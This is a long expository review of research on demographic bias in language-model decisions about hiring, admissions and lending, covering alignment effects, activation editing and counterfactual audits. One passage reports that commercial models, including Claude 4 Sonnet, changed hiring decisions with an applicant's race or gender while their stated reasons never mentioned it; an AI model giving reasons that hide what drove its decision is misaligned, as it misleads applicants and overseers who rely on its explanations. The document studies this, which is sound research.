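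A model that chooses mostly at random treats groups almost equally, whatever its associations. If a model chose at random in four cases out of five and otherwise decided like the aligned models, it would choose a woman over an identical man 50.6% of the time, the same rate as the base models. Alignment training may therefore have revealed an existing preference by teaching the models to do the task.

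Being a woman was worth the same as 3.3 months of work experience in the base models and 3.8 months in the aligned models. The advantage of being Black rose from 2.4 to 2.9 months. By a rough calculation from the reported standard errors, both increases could be due to chance. The disability penalty fell from 4.4 to 2.6 months, a change that chance would not easily explain. Alignment training increased the disability penalty in absolute terms but reduced it relative to work experience and to each of the other four qualifications.

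After alignment training, the models give disability more absolute weight, so a disabled candidate loses more often to an equally qualified one. But when one candidate is clearly better, the aligned models are much more likely than the base models to choose that person, whatever their identity. Researchers could test whether the base models already had the same preferences by giving them worked examples until they weigh qualifications properly, then measuring the effects of identity again.

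The hiring results are compatible with the findings on dialect. Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race and used CVs written in neutral standard English. A model could favour candidates who say they are Black and still mark down a cover letter in African American English. Testing only stated race would miss this bias against the dialect.

### Gender training and its effects on other groups

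Training against one kind of bias can also change how a model treats other groups. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) call this bias spillover in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*. They gave aligned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B further preference training on 3,847 BBQ questions about gender, teaching the models to prefer the correct answer over each of the two wrong ones. They then tested the models on other gender questions and on the rest of BBQ.

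Overall accuracy rose for every group in all three models. On ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "unknown", some results got worse:

| Ambiguous questions about | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 88.6% → 99.4% | 69.6% → 89.4% | 99.4% → 100% |
| Race | 88.7% → 95.3% | 68.5% → 80.1% | 94.8% → 96.3% |
| Physical appearance | 88.8% → 77.8% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 88.1% → 85.7% |
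| Disability | 76.9% → 79.1% | 50.8% → 46.8% | 91.1% → 95.4% |
| Sexual orientation | 92.4% → 92.3% | 73.4% → 67.8% | 96.3% → 94.2% |

Physical appearance was the only category in which all three models clearly got worse. Llama also lost accuracy on disability and sexual orientation. The significance tests for Qwen need checking, because one reported p-value is 1.611 and a p-value can't exceed 1.

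These losses don't show in the overall scores because accuracy rose on questions where the text gives the answer. For physical appearance, Llama's accuracy on such questions rose from 68.0% to 88.2%. The training may have made the models more willing to name a person, which would raise accuracy when the text gives the answer and lower it when it doesn't. Accuracy also doesn't measure which person a model wrongly names, so the losses could come from stereotypes or from guesses that sometimes match a stereotype and sometimes go against it.

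Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they trained and tested on the same format, which makes it hard to separate learning about gender from learning how to answer BBQ questions. A control model trained on BBQ-style questions that don't involve social groups would help separate the two. If the control model also got worse on physical appearance, the cause would be the format rather than the training on gender.

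## Experiments that edit a model's internal representations while it decides

Researchers can also change a model's associations without retraining it. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Researchers can alter these numbers before the next layer uses them, as Bouchouchi and colleagues did with a gender direction. Other researchers have applied the technique to hiring, admissions and lending, where they can compare a model's decision about an applicant with and without the edit.

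### Finding a direction and editing it

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited race and gender while models screened résumés. Their method has five steps:

1. Give the model short texts about decisions that differ only in a person's race or gender, and record the activations at every layer.
2. For each attribute, subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation and rescale the whole to length 1. This is the direction u.
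3. Measure how far each group's average extends along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to that midpoint, at every layer and every word.
5. Compare the decisions with those of the unedited model.

The fourth step uses the formula

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose that texts about white people average 3 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 1. The midpoint is 2, so every activation is set to 2 along that direction, whoever the applicant is. The projection method of Bolukbasi and colleagues would set the value to 0, which may be far from the values the model normally computes. In early tests, setting it to 0 worked for two models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

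Editing every layer makes it harder for the model to infer the attribute again from the rest of the text. Other researchers edit a single layer. They try the edit at each layer and choose the one where it affects the decision most strongly or most accurately.

### Hiring decisions with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real information technology résumés and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The models answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether the applicant should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness.

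With a bare prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows the results for Meta, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's interview rates and averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean the models favoured Black applicants or women.

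| Model | Race gap, bare prompt | Race gap, Meta | Race gap, Meta, edited | Gender gap, Meta | Gender gap, Meta, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The edit nearly closed the racial gaps and reduced the larger gender gaps by about half or more. It worked equally well on race when the prompt described General Motors and asked for only the top 10% of candidates, reducing gaps of 2.5 to 5.7 points to at most 0.6.

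Some gaps are larger than the averages. With one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B accepted 55.9% of women and 50.5% of men, a wider gap than before the edit. Each rate comes from 222 decisions, so the difference is 12 decisions.

Instructions alone did not reliably eliminate bias. Mistral's racial gap with the Meta text was 4.1 points after a long warning about legal consequences and 14.9 points after a request to check for hidden assumptions. Every prompt contained an instruction, so these figures measure the remaining bias but not how much the instructions reduced it. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also found that, in a Japanese setting, five models favoured women despite an instruction to disregard names and gender.

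The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured Black applicants, by 6 to 9 points, when the prompt described Meta. When the models had to give reasons before deciding (with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4), the gaps fell below 4 points. They rose again to between 5 and 8 points when the models were also told to select only the top candidates. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' reasons, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's identity changed.

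The reason realistic details increased the gaps is less clear. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Stricter selection may be part of it. With the bare prompt, the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants, so few were close to the cut-off. With Meta's text, Mistral accepted 40% and Gemma-3 12B accepted 54%, and these two had the largest racial gaps. The details may have exposed preferences the models already had.

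The edit also changed some models' overall interview rates. In Mistral, it lowered the rate for Black applicants from 45.5% to 32.7% and hardly changed the rate for white applicants. In Gemma-3 12B, it raised both rates, from 58.6% to 67.1% for Black applicants and from 48.3% to 66.9% for white applicants. Gemma's overall rate rose by 13.5 points. Raising white applicants to the original rate of Black applicants would have increased it by only about 5 points, though Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias. An employer who applied the edit would have to reset the cut-off for interviews.

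The edits reduced general ability only slightly in most models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B and 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B. Gemma-3 12B's score fell more, from 73.2% to 69.5%.

### A representation of race that depended on the prompt

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reports less consistent results with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models read short invented profiles and decided whether to admit or hire the applicant, whose name suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. Gemma admitted 62.0% of applicants with white names and 49.8% of those with Black names. Llama hired Asian applicants most often and white applicants least often.

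Nguyen and Tan used training to find a "race subspace", a set of directions that together represent race, instead of calculating one direction from averages. The training procedure copies part of one applicant's activations into another's and adjusts which part it copies until the model decides as it would if the second applicant had the first one's name. For Gemma, the best subspace had 500 dimensions out of 2,048 and gave the expected decision in up to 85% of tests. The researchers then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races, at one layer and only at the end of the prompt.

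Their bias score is the standard deviation of the four decisions on each profile, one for each race, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0. The score is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if every profile gets a "yes" for two races and a "no" for the other two.

| Model and task | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
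|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | +5.0 |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | +2.3 |
| Llama, admissions | 14.20 | 9.58 | +1.1 |
| Llama, hiring | 26.79 | 37.84 | −12.5 |

The edit reduced Gemma's bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. In Llama's hiring decisions, it replaced one bias with a stronger one. The acceptance rate for white applicants rose from 50.0% to 84.5%, while that for Asian applicants fell from 83.0% to 19.8%.

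A low bias score can also mean that a model has stopped making useful decisions. When Nguyen and Tan deleted the race subspace from Gemma's representations in a hiring task, instead of averaging it, the score fell to 0 because the model rejected everyone. Several anti-bias instructions had the same effect, but a simple request not to discriminate raised the score from 8.55 to 20.34.

To test whether the subspace worked with other prompts, the researchers trained it on admissions profiles written as ordinary sentences and applied it to three other tasks. In hiring, it lowered Gemma's bias score from 7.28 to 2.67 and changed the acceptance rate by only 4.3 points. When the same admissions details appeared as a bulleted list, the score fell from 9.50 to 3.11, but the model now rejected almost everyone. When the profile stated the applicant's race, the score fell from 22.32 to 4.83. But averaging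 the entire activation worked about as well, so the improvement may have had little to do with the race subspace.

Karvonen and Marks took their directions from texts that were not résumés, yet the edit worked with every company description they tried. Their models were at least four times as large as Nguyen and Tan's, and they edited every layer. They also removed only one direction for each attribute. Nguyen and Tan's subspace covered about a quarter of Gemma's activations, so it probably contained other information about the applicant, and the search for the subspace may have fitted it to the wording of one prompt. Neither study varied these features separately.

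### Adding a direction instead of removing it

Several studies from 2026 strengthen a direction to test whether it can affect a decision, whereas removing the direction tests whether the model relies on it in ordinary use.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3% of applicants with white names and 27.1% of those with Black names. The researchers then took the average difference between the model's activations for the two groups and added it to the activations for 32 approved applications with white names. Adding it at 40 times its normal size in the middle layers turned almost all the approvals into denials. Making the opposite change for applications with Black names had much less effect. In Qwen 2.5, decisions about applicants with Black names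 were easier to change than those about applicants with white names.

The experiment shows that information about race can affect these decisions, but not that it normally does. The average difference was only about 1% as large as an activation, so multiplying it by 40 creates a large disturbance, which could change a decision for reasons unrelated to race. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. But those differences were smaller, so they disturbed the model less at the same multiplier.

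*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) describes an experiment that edited the model's assessment of the applicant instead of its representation of the applicant's identity. Fuentes and Mueller calculated an "expertise" direction from statements by experts and novices, then tested its effect on a version of Karvonen and Marks's hiring task. Gemma-2 2B recommended hiring 49.6% of applicants without the edit, 74.6% when they added the direction and 24.8% when they subtracted it.

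Fuentes and Mueller report that internal expertise scores varied with applicants' race and gender, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between the groups. A biased internal score may therefore have no visible effect on decisions. The score is also an imperfect guide to which factors affect a model's decisions, since in Llama 3 8B, rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones.

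A model's output can change even when the original information remains in its representations. When Simai and colleagues added a gender direction to Llama 2 7B's representations, 92.6% of them came to favour words of the intended gender. Yet a newly trained classifier could identify the original gender from the edited representations 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before the edit.

### Why editing can work where earlier debiasing failed

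This kind of edit runs every time the model reads an application, so later training cannot undo it. In the experiments by Steed and colleagues, the fine-tuning data alone could teach a model the bias. Karvonen and Marks did not train their models on past hiring decisions, so the models had no new examples to relearn a bias from.

Methods such as Context-debias weaken stereotypes about words, while Karvonen and Marks hide the applicant's demographic group from the model. As they point out, the edited model may still associate nursing with caregiving and so with women. But if the edit removes the information that an applicant is a woman, the model can't easily apply the stereotype to her.

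Hiding identity also works when researchers don't know which group a model favours, which is useful because the direction of bias varies. The models Karvonen and Marks studied favoured Black applicants, while the Gemma model Nguyen and Tan studied favoured white and Asian ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found that the direction of racial and gender bias in hiring had reversed across model generations. Training a model against one stereotype could increase its bias if it is already biased in the opposite direction.

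Editing's apparent advantage over fine-tuning comes partly from how the studies measured success. Karvonen and Marks compared identical résumés with different names, so an edit that hides the name's meaning should close the gap almost automatically. The fine-tuning studies mostly compared real women and men, and a gap between real applicants could remain after editing too, as it did when Tokpo and colleagues used SentDebias.

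The evidence also doesn't show that editing works better than further training. In a reply to *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, one of its authors confirmed that they had not tested fine-tuning. The author also agreed with a reader that real job descriptions include much more detail about the work and its requirements than the prompts did.

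### Proxies, side effects and relevant attributes

Models can infer identity from details other than names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* tested this with anonymised résumés. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified gender with an F1 score of 0.91 when all the cues were present, but about 0.25 without activities and hobbies. It inferred ethnicity mainly from the languages an applicant spoke.

Whether an edit stops such a proxy from affecting decisions depends on how the model uses it. Fixing the gender direction could stop a model from inferring from rugby that an applicant is a man and then favouring him, but it would not stop a model that gives points directly for rugby, as in the earlier scoring example.

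Karvonen and Marks tested a proxy for race by replacing applicants' names with membership of a university's alumni network. Before the edit, both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B favored applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, by 7.6 points over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. After it, Mistral disfavored them by 1.0 point and Gemma by 2.1 points. Because the edit used a race direction derived from other texts, the models had probably inferred race from the university. Hobbies or languages might affect decisions more directly, but Karvonen and Marks did not test the edit on them.

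In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) address proxies in a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They compare each record with two altered versions. One changes only the sensitive attribute, such as sex, while the other also changes details that a language model judges to depend on it. The second version covers more proxies, but it relies on the language model's assumptions about how women and men differ.

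Editing several attributes at once is less precise. Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender together by subtracting a correction for each. Their formula sets both attributes exactly to their midpoints only if the directions for race and gender are at right angles. Otherwise, the correction for gender also shifts the value for race. They treated each attribute as having two groups. They did not test age or disability, although aligned models penalised disabled candidates in the hiring study by Wang, Shen and Thaler.

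Edits can also affect attributes that nobody meant to change. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), strengthening a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet related to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score on BBQ by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Stronger edits made the model worse at general knowledge questions. Editing another feature, related to considering multiple perspectives, reduced several biases without lowering accuracy on BBQ. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering against social bias suppressed stereotypes in pre-trained models, but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones.

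All these edits require access to a model's activations. Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but they could edit only models with publicly available weights. An employer who uses a commercial model through an online service would usually need the provider to make the edit.

Someone also has to decide which attributes the model should ignore. Fuentes and Mueller treat race, gender and socio-economic status as irrelevant to a person's expertise, but they treat profession, education and whether someone is a child or an adult as relevant. An attribute that is irrelevant to one decision can be essential to another. A patient's sex, for example, can affect a diagnosis, so an edit that makes hiring fairer could make medical advice worse.

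## Audits of hiring and lending decisions that change only the applicant's identity

Employers can't edit a commercial model's activations, but they can use a counterfactual audit to test whether an applicant's identity affects its decisions. Bertrand and Mullainathan ran an audit like this on human employers in 2004.

The method is more precise with a model than with an employer. Field experiments compare average responses from many recruiters, so they can't show whether any single rejection was due to the name. An audit of a model can show this if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

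These audits show that identity affected a decision, but not why. The model may have applied a stereotype, overcorrected for one or reacted to an unfamiliar name. The direction of the difference and association measures from the same model can help distinguish these explanations.

### Seventy decisions and the log-odds scale

Several recent audits reuse a test from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023). With a language model's help, the researchers wrote 70 hypothetical decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, make a job offer, issue a visa or give a patient a kidney. They used hypothetical decisions to anticipate future uses of language models and because experiments on real people raise privacy and ethical problems. Each text gives points for and against a person's request and ends with a yes-or-no question, where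 "yes" favours the person. One version states the person's age, race and gender. It combines the 70 decisions with nine ages, five races and three genders (female, male and non-binary), which makes 9,450 prompts. Another version conveys race and gender through names.

The test measures how far a change of identity moves the probability of "yes", on a logarithmic scale:

log-odds = log(probability of "yes" / probability of "no")

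The gap between two groups is the difference between their log-odds. A gap of 1.0 raises a probability from 50% to 73%, while a gap of 0.1 raises it to 52.5%. If the starting probability is 95%, the same 0.1 gap raises it only to 95.5%. The scale makes close decisions comparable with nearly certain ones, but it can make a difference look more important than it is. For example, raising a probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, but a model that picks the more likely answer approves the person either way.

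Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2, an Anthropic model, favoured women, non-binary people and racial minorities in these decisions. This is the opposite of what field experiments find for race, and it was an early sign that a model's decisions don't necessarily reproduce the discrimination in society.

### Small gaps and changed answers

Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, ran the test on six "decision models", which are language models that return a probability for each of a few options so that other software can act on the most likely one. One was Jev, a closed model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. The others were open models, including ones from Perplexity, Cloudflare and IBM. Havinga found no measurements of bias in the makers' documentation.

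Five of the six models gave women a significantly higher probability of a favourable answer than men, by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds. The sixth, Liquid AI's d1, also favoured women, but its gap of 0.018 could be due to chance. The same five models favoured non-binary people over men, usually by as much or more. The average advantage for women was at most 1.5 percentage points in probability.

Havinga compared the models' top answers in 3,150 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the person was a man or a woman. Depending on the model, the answer changed in 34 to 110 pairs, or about 1% to 3.5%. Most changes favoured the woman, but those in Perplexity's model went both ways, and those in d1 more often favoured the man. A few of Jev's changes may be noise, because its top answer also changed for 1.4% of prompts when Havinga sent them again. The other models repeated their answers exactly,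 so the change of gender must have caused their changes.

Age had a larger effect than gender in IBM's and Cloudflare's models. Raising a person's age from 20 to 100 lowered their log-odds by about 0.32 in IBM's model and about 0.18 in Cloudflare's.

Makers of decision models advise their customers to act only on confident answers and handle the rest in another way, for example by passing them to a person. Havinga tested a filter that TypeSafe AI gives as an example. For a question with k options, it calculates

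confidence = (k × highest probability − 1) / (k − 1)

and keeps answers with a confidence of at least 0.5. For a yes-or-no question, this requires a probability of at least 75%. The filter caught nearly all the decisions that depended on gender. Only one of the changed pairs, from Cloudflare's model, had both answers above the limit.

However, a filter that sends less certain approvals to review can create a difference between applicants. Suppose a model approves a woman with a probability of 76% and an otherwise identical man with 74%. If the filter's cutoff falls between the two, the woman gets her loan at once and the man has to wait for a review. An audit that compares only the model's top answers would miss this difference, because both are "yes".

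The filter also did less well on questions about stereotypes. Havinga gave the models ambiguous BBQ questions about gender and looked at the cases where they named a person instead of answering "unknown".

| Model | Answers naming a person | Share that fit the stereotype | Answers kept by the filter | Share that fit the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 347 | 76% | 212 | 85% |
| Cloudflare | 190 | 76% | 79 | 85% |
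| Perplexity | 43 | 81% | 16 | 100% |
| Liquid AI | 124 | 72% | 30 | 67% |

Jev never named a person, and the filter removed every answer in which the remaining model did. In three of the four models in the table, the filter removed a smaller proportion of stereotyped answers than of others. IBM's model gave about 264 stereotyped answers and 83 that went against the stereotype. The filter kept about 180 of the stereotyped answers and 32 of the others. This cut the number of stereotyped answers by about a third, but a larger share of the remaining answers was stereotyped. A company that checks only confident answers could therefore find a stronger stereotype than the unfiltered model has, even though the filter prevented many errors.

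### Stated identities, names and close decisions

The size of a gap also depends on how the prompt reveals a person's identity. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, adapted the 70 decisions with support from the Dutch employment agency UWV. They translated the texts into Dutch and varied the person's age, gender and background. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered each text in both languages, once with the identity stated and once with each of four names that suggested it. The table gives the gaps in log-odds, where a positive number means the model favoured women over men or African Americans over European Americans.

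| Model and language | Women, stated | Women, by name | African Americans, stated | African Americans, by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 0.194 | 0.043 | 0.157 | 0.055 |
| GPT-3.5, Dutch | 0.274 | 0.140 | 0.380 | 0.059 |
| GPT-4o, English | 0.107 | 0.007 | 0.327 | 0.157 |
| GPT-4o, Dutch | 0.094 | 0.016 | 0.407 | 0.051 |

Every gap was smaller when only a name suggested the identity, and just two of the eight gaps based on names were statistically significant. Real applications usually contain a name rather than a statement of race, so tests with stated identities may overestimate the effect on applicants. Age, which the prompts always stated, had a more consistent effect. The models favoured 25-year-olds over 65-year-olds in all eight conditions, by 0.06 to 0.25.

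Not every minority benefited. GPT-3.5 was significantly less favourable to Turkish people than to European Americans when the text stated their background. GPT-4o put people of Dutch background at a disadvantage when it answered in Dutch. A simple preference for minorities over majorities does not explain both results.

The average gap over all 70 decisions is much smaller than the gap in the close ones. When GPT-4o answered in Dutch and the text stated the person's background, African Americans had a 3.7-point higher probability of "yes" than European Americans. In the ten decisions where the model's average probability of "yes" was between 5% and 95%, the gap was 19.5 points. In the other 60, the model was almost certain of its answer regardless of the person's background. An audit that includes many easy cases will therefore show a small average gap, even if identity often matters for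 borderline applicants.

The 11 financial decisions in the test concern mortgages, other loans, credit cards, an insurance claim and similar matters. Identity mattered more in these than in the test as a whole:

| Attribute | Average gap, all decisions (points) | Average gap, finance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 3.11 | 5.31 |
| Gender | 2.09 | 5.39 |
| Age | 1.51 | 2.85 |

The figures combine two models, two languages and both ways of revealing identity, and they show the size of the gaps but not their direction. With only 11 decisions, one or two unusual texts could account for much of the difference. In Tripathy and Buckmann's larger mortgage experiment, described in the previous section, Gemma-3 12B approved applicants with white and Black names at nearly the same rate. That experiment revealed identity only through names, which also had weaker effects in Huijzer and Chen's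 study.

A bank can approve two equally reliable borrowers but charge one of them more interest. A test with yes-or-no answers can't measure this, so an audit of a lender's model would also have to compare the interest rates it suggests.

### Instructions to ignore identity

The easiest way to reduce such gaps is to tell the model to disregard identity. Huijzer and Chen tried five additions to the prompt. One stated rules of equal treatment, another described how much a wrong decision could hurt someone, and a third told the model that it was an expert in unbiased judgement. The other two combined the rules with the expert role, and one of these also listed steps for reaching a decision.

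The longest instruction, with rules, a role and steps, worked best, reducing the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27% on average. Instructions reduced the gap more when the text stated the person's identity (by 15% on average) than when a name implied it (9%). All five instructions helped with GPT-4o, while the results for GPT-3.5 were mixed.

Huijzer and Chen also examined whether bias enters when a model only summarises a case for someone else to decide. They used three steps:

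1. Have the model summarise the text about a person whose identity is known.
2. Use a script to mask the words that reveal the person's identity.
3. Have the model make the decision from the masked summary.

After the masking, the decisions would still differ if the summaries emphasised different facts for men and women, but they hardly differed. Only one comparison was statistically significant, a slight advantage for 25-year-olds in GPT-3.5's English summaries, and with so many comparisons it could be due to chance. The summaries did not differ noticeably in sentiment or length either. The instructions therefore had almost no bias to remove from the summaries, and Huijzer and Chen report the instructions' effects only for decisions. The result covers the content of the summaries, not how a model would decide if it could still see the name at the top.

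A model can show a smaller gap between groups and still be influenced by identity. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared a model's answers with those it gives when the prompt omits the person's race and gender. They presented 65 of the 70 decisions with each of eight combinations of race and gender, and once in a blind version that gives neither and calls the person "they". The table shows how far, on average, the answers of Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 were from their own blind answers, in log-odds.

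| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Estimate your answer if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only from a rewritten text without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, but the first three partly reduced the systematic differences between groups, and the last left no significant difference. Both can happen at once. For example, a model's blind answer could have log-odds of 0, and its answers for a woman and a man could have log-odds of 1 and −1. The gap between them is 2, and each is 1 away from the blind answer. If an instruction moves both answers to 3, the gap disappears, but each answer is now 3 away from the blind one.

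The equal shift in this example is fair to both applicants, but it changes who gets approved. Some of the instructions made the models more likely to answer "yes" in general, as some edits to activations had done. The instructions also overcorrected in some cases. GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 when deciding whether to award a scholarship, but it favoured women by 1.95 when Christian and Mazor told it to estimate what it would answer if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender.

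The distances in the table don't measure how many decisions changed. If GPT-4.1 was already almost certain in most cases, a shift of several units may have left the top answer the same. Some of the shift may also come from the added wording itself, since models are sensitive to prompt changes unrelated to identity.

A more reliable method is to let the model consult a copy of itself that isn't given the person's race or gender. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen a tool for doing this. When told to ignore identity or to estimate a blind answer, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% to 35% of cases and Qwen in 8% to 30%. Qwen often revealed the person's gender to its copy by writing "he" or "she". But when the researchers supplied the answer of a properly blinded copy, both models usually adopted it. Their answers were then closer to the blind ones than when they had no instruction, and no group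 had a significant advantage.

An employer could get the same result more simply by removing names and pronouns before giving the model the application. Both methods leave any proxies for identity in the application.

### Résumés written by one model and screened by another

Applicants increasingly have a language model write the résumé that another model will read, and the writing model can add proxies that the applicant never chose. *Automating inequality?*, a study published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in November 2026, examined both the writing and the screening. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, 60 for each occupation and model. They randomly assigned a gender in each prompt, then removed direct references to gender from the résumés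 and trained a classifier to guess the assigned gender from the remaining text. The classifier was right 81% of the time.

In the masked summaries of Huijzer and Chen, by contrast, gender made almost no difference. One likely reason is that a summary must follow an existing text, while a model writing a résumé from a short prompt can invent details. Bot Mutiny reports that more specific information about education and experience reduced some of the differences between the résumés. The two studies also measured different things, and a classifier may detect gender in wording that doesn't affect a decision.

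A counterfactual audit that changes only the name on a finished résumé would miss any effect of these differences in wording. To measure the whole effect, the auditor has to change the gender in the prompt that produces the résumé. The study separated the two effects, so it could also measure bias in the screening alone.

The average gap in screening scores across all occupations was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some occupations dominated by men and at an advantage in some dominated by women. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, says that scores differed by about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. Suggested salaries differed by 1.6% on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000, which is much less than the real pay gap.

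He thinks the opposing gaps are one reason earlier audits seemed to contradict each other, because each audit's result depends on its mix of jobs. If women lose 5 points in engineering and gain 5 in nursing, an audit with equal numbers of each job shows no overall bias, while an audit with three engineering jobs for every nursing job shows an average loss of 2.5 points. Neither average reveals the 5-point loss for women who apply to be engineers. He therefore wants audits to report results for each occupation.

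The mix of jobs can't fully explain the results. The aligned models that Wang, Shen and Thaler tested favoured women on average across 177 occupations. The résumé study found that results varied between models and depended on whether the application stated the applicant's gender or implied it with a name.

Instructions also worked badly here. Carrasco Farré reports that asking the models to be neutral had almost no effect, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, far more than the gap it was meant to correct. In his experience, many companies rely on such instructions.

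### A small gap and a limited number of places

Even a 2.7% difference in score can affect who is selected. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, female candidates were 4.8 percentage points less likely than male candidates to pass the first screening.

A gap of 4.8 percentage points between the pass rates of men and equally qualified women fails the four-fifths rule whenever fewer than 24% of the men pass. For example, if 20% of the men pass, only 15.2% of the women do, which is 76% of the men's rate and below the rule's 80% threshold.

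An average gap in scores can even point in the wrong direction. Suppose ten women and ten men apply for two places, and each woman has the same qualifications as one of the men. The two best pairs deserve a score of 90. The model gives the men in these pairs 91 and the women 90. In the other eight pairs, none of whom scores above 70, it gives the woman one point more than the man. Across all ten pairs, women score 0.6 points higher on average:

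(8 × 1 − 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.6

Both places still go to men, although an auditor who looked only at average scores would conclude that the model favours women. To find out who benefits, the auditor has to rank the applicants, fill as many places as the employer really has, and count how many go to each group.

The same problem affects debiasing. In this example, lowering women's scores by 0.6 points would close the average gap, but men would still get both places. Giving the women in the top two pairs the same scores as their male counterparts would widen the average gap to 0.8 points in women's favour, but the choice between the four best applicants would no longer depend on gender.

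### Decisions that follow a stereotype and decisions that do not

Audits of yes-or-no decisions now mostly find a preference for women. Gao and colleagues compared how often 13 models recommended otherwise identical male and female applicants. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest type of model in the group, significantly favoured men. Ten of the other 12 significantly favoured women, by 0.18 points (Gemma 4 31B) to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had no measurable gap.

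GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the only model that favoured white applicants, and models that leaned more towards women also tended to lean more towards Black applicants. Gao and colleagues think alignment training may have shifted both preferences. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because one unusual model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, can strongly affect a correlation across 13 models.

A model's preferences can depend on the combination of an applicant's race and gender. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) describes a study in which five leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men compared with equally qualified candidates. An audit that reported only averages by race, or only averages by gender, could miss the disadvantage to Black men.

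Advice about pay shows the opposite bias, in favor of men. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), four models recommended target salaries in 80,000 queries that differed in the candidate's name. All four suggested significantly higher targets for men, by 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. A smaller experiment that stated the candidate's gender gave the same result for every combination of occupation and age. The models also recommended a wider range of acceptable offers to men.

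This fits the study by Nghiem and colleagues, mentioned earlier, in which models preferred women as candidates but suggested lower salaries for them. This may be partly because the two tasks call for different knowledge. Choosing whom to interview resembles the cases that developers use to teach models about discrimination, while recommending what salary to ask for can lead the model to predict what such a person usually earns, and women earn less on average. No one has tested this explanation directly.

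Havinga's study measured both associations and decisions in the same models. All six models preferred the stereotyped sentence in 64% to 77% of StereoSet's items about gender. When the five open models named a person in ambiguous BBQ questions, that person fitted the stereotype in 59% to 81% of cases. Yet these models mostly favoured women in decisions about loans, visas and jobs. A developer who saw only the association scores might have expected the models to discriminate against women.

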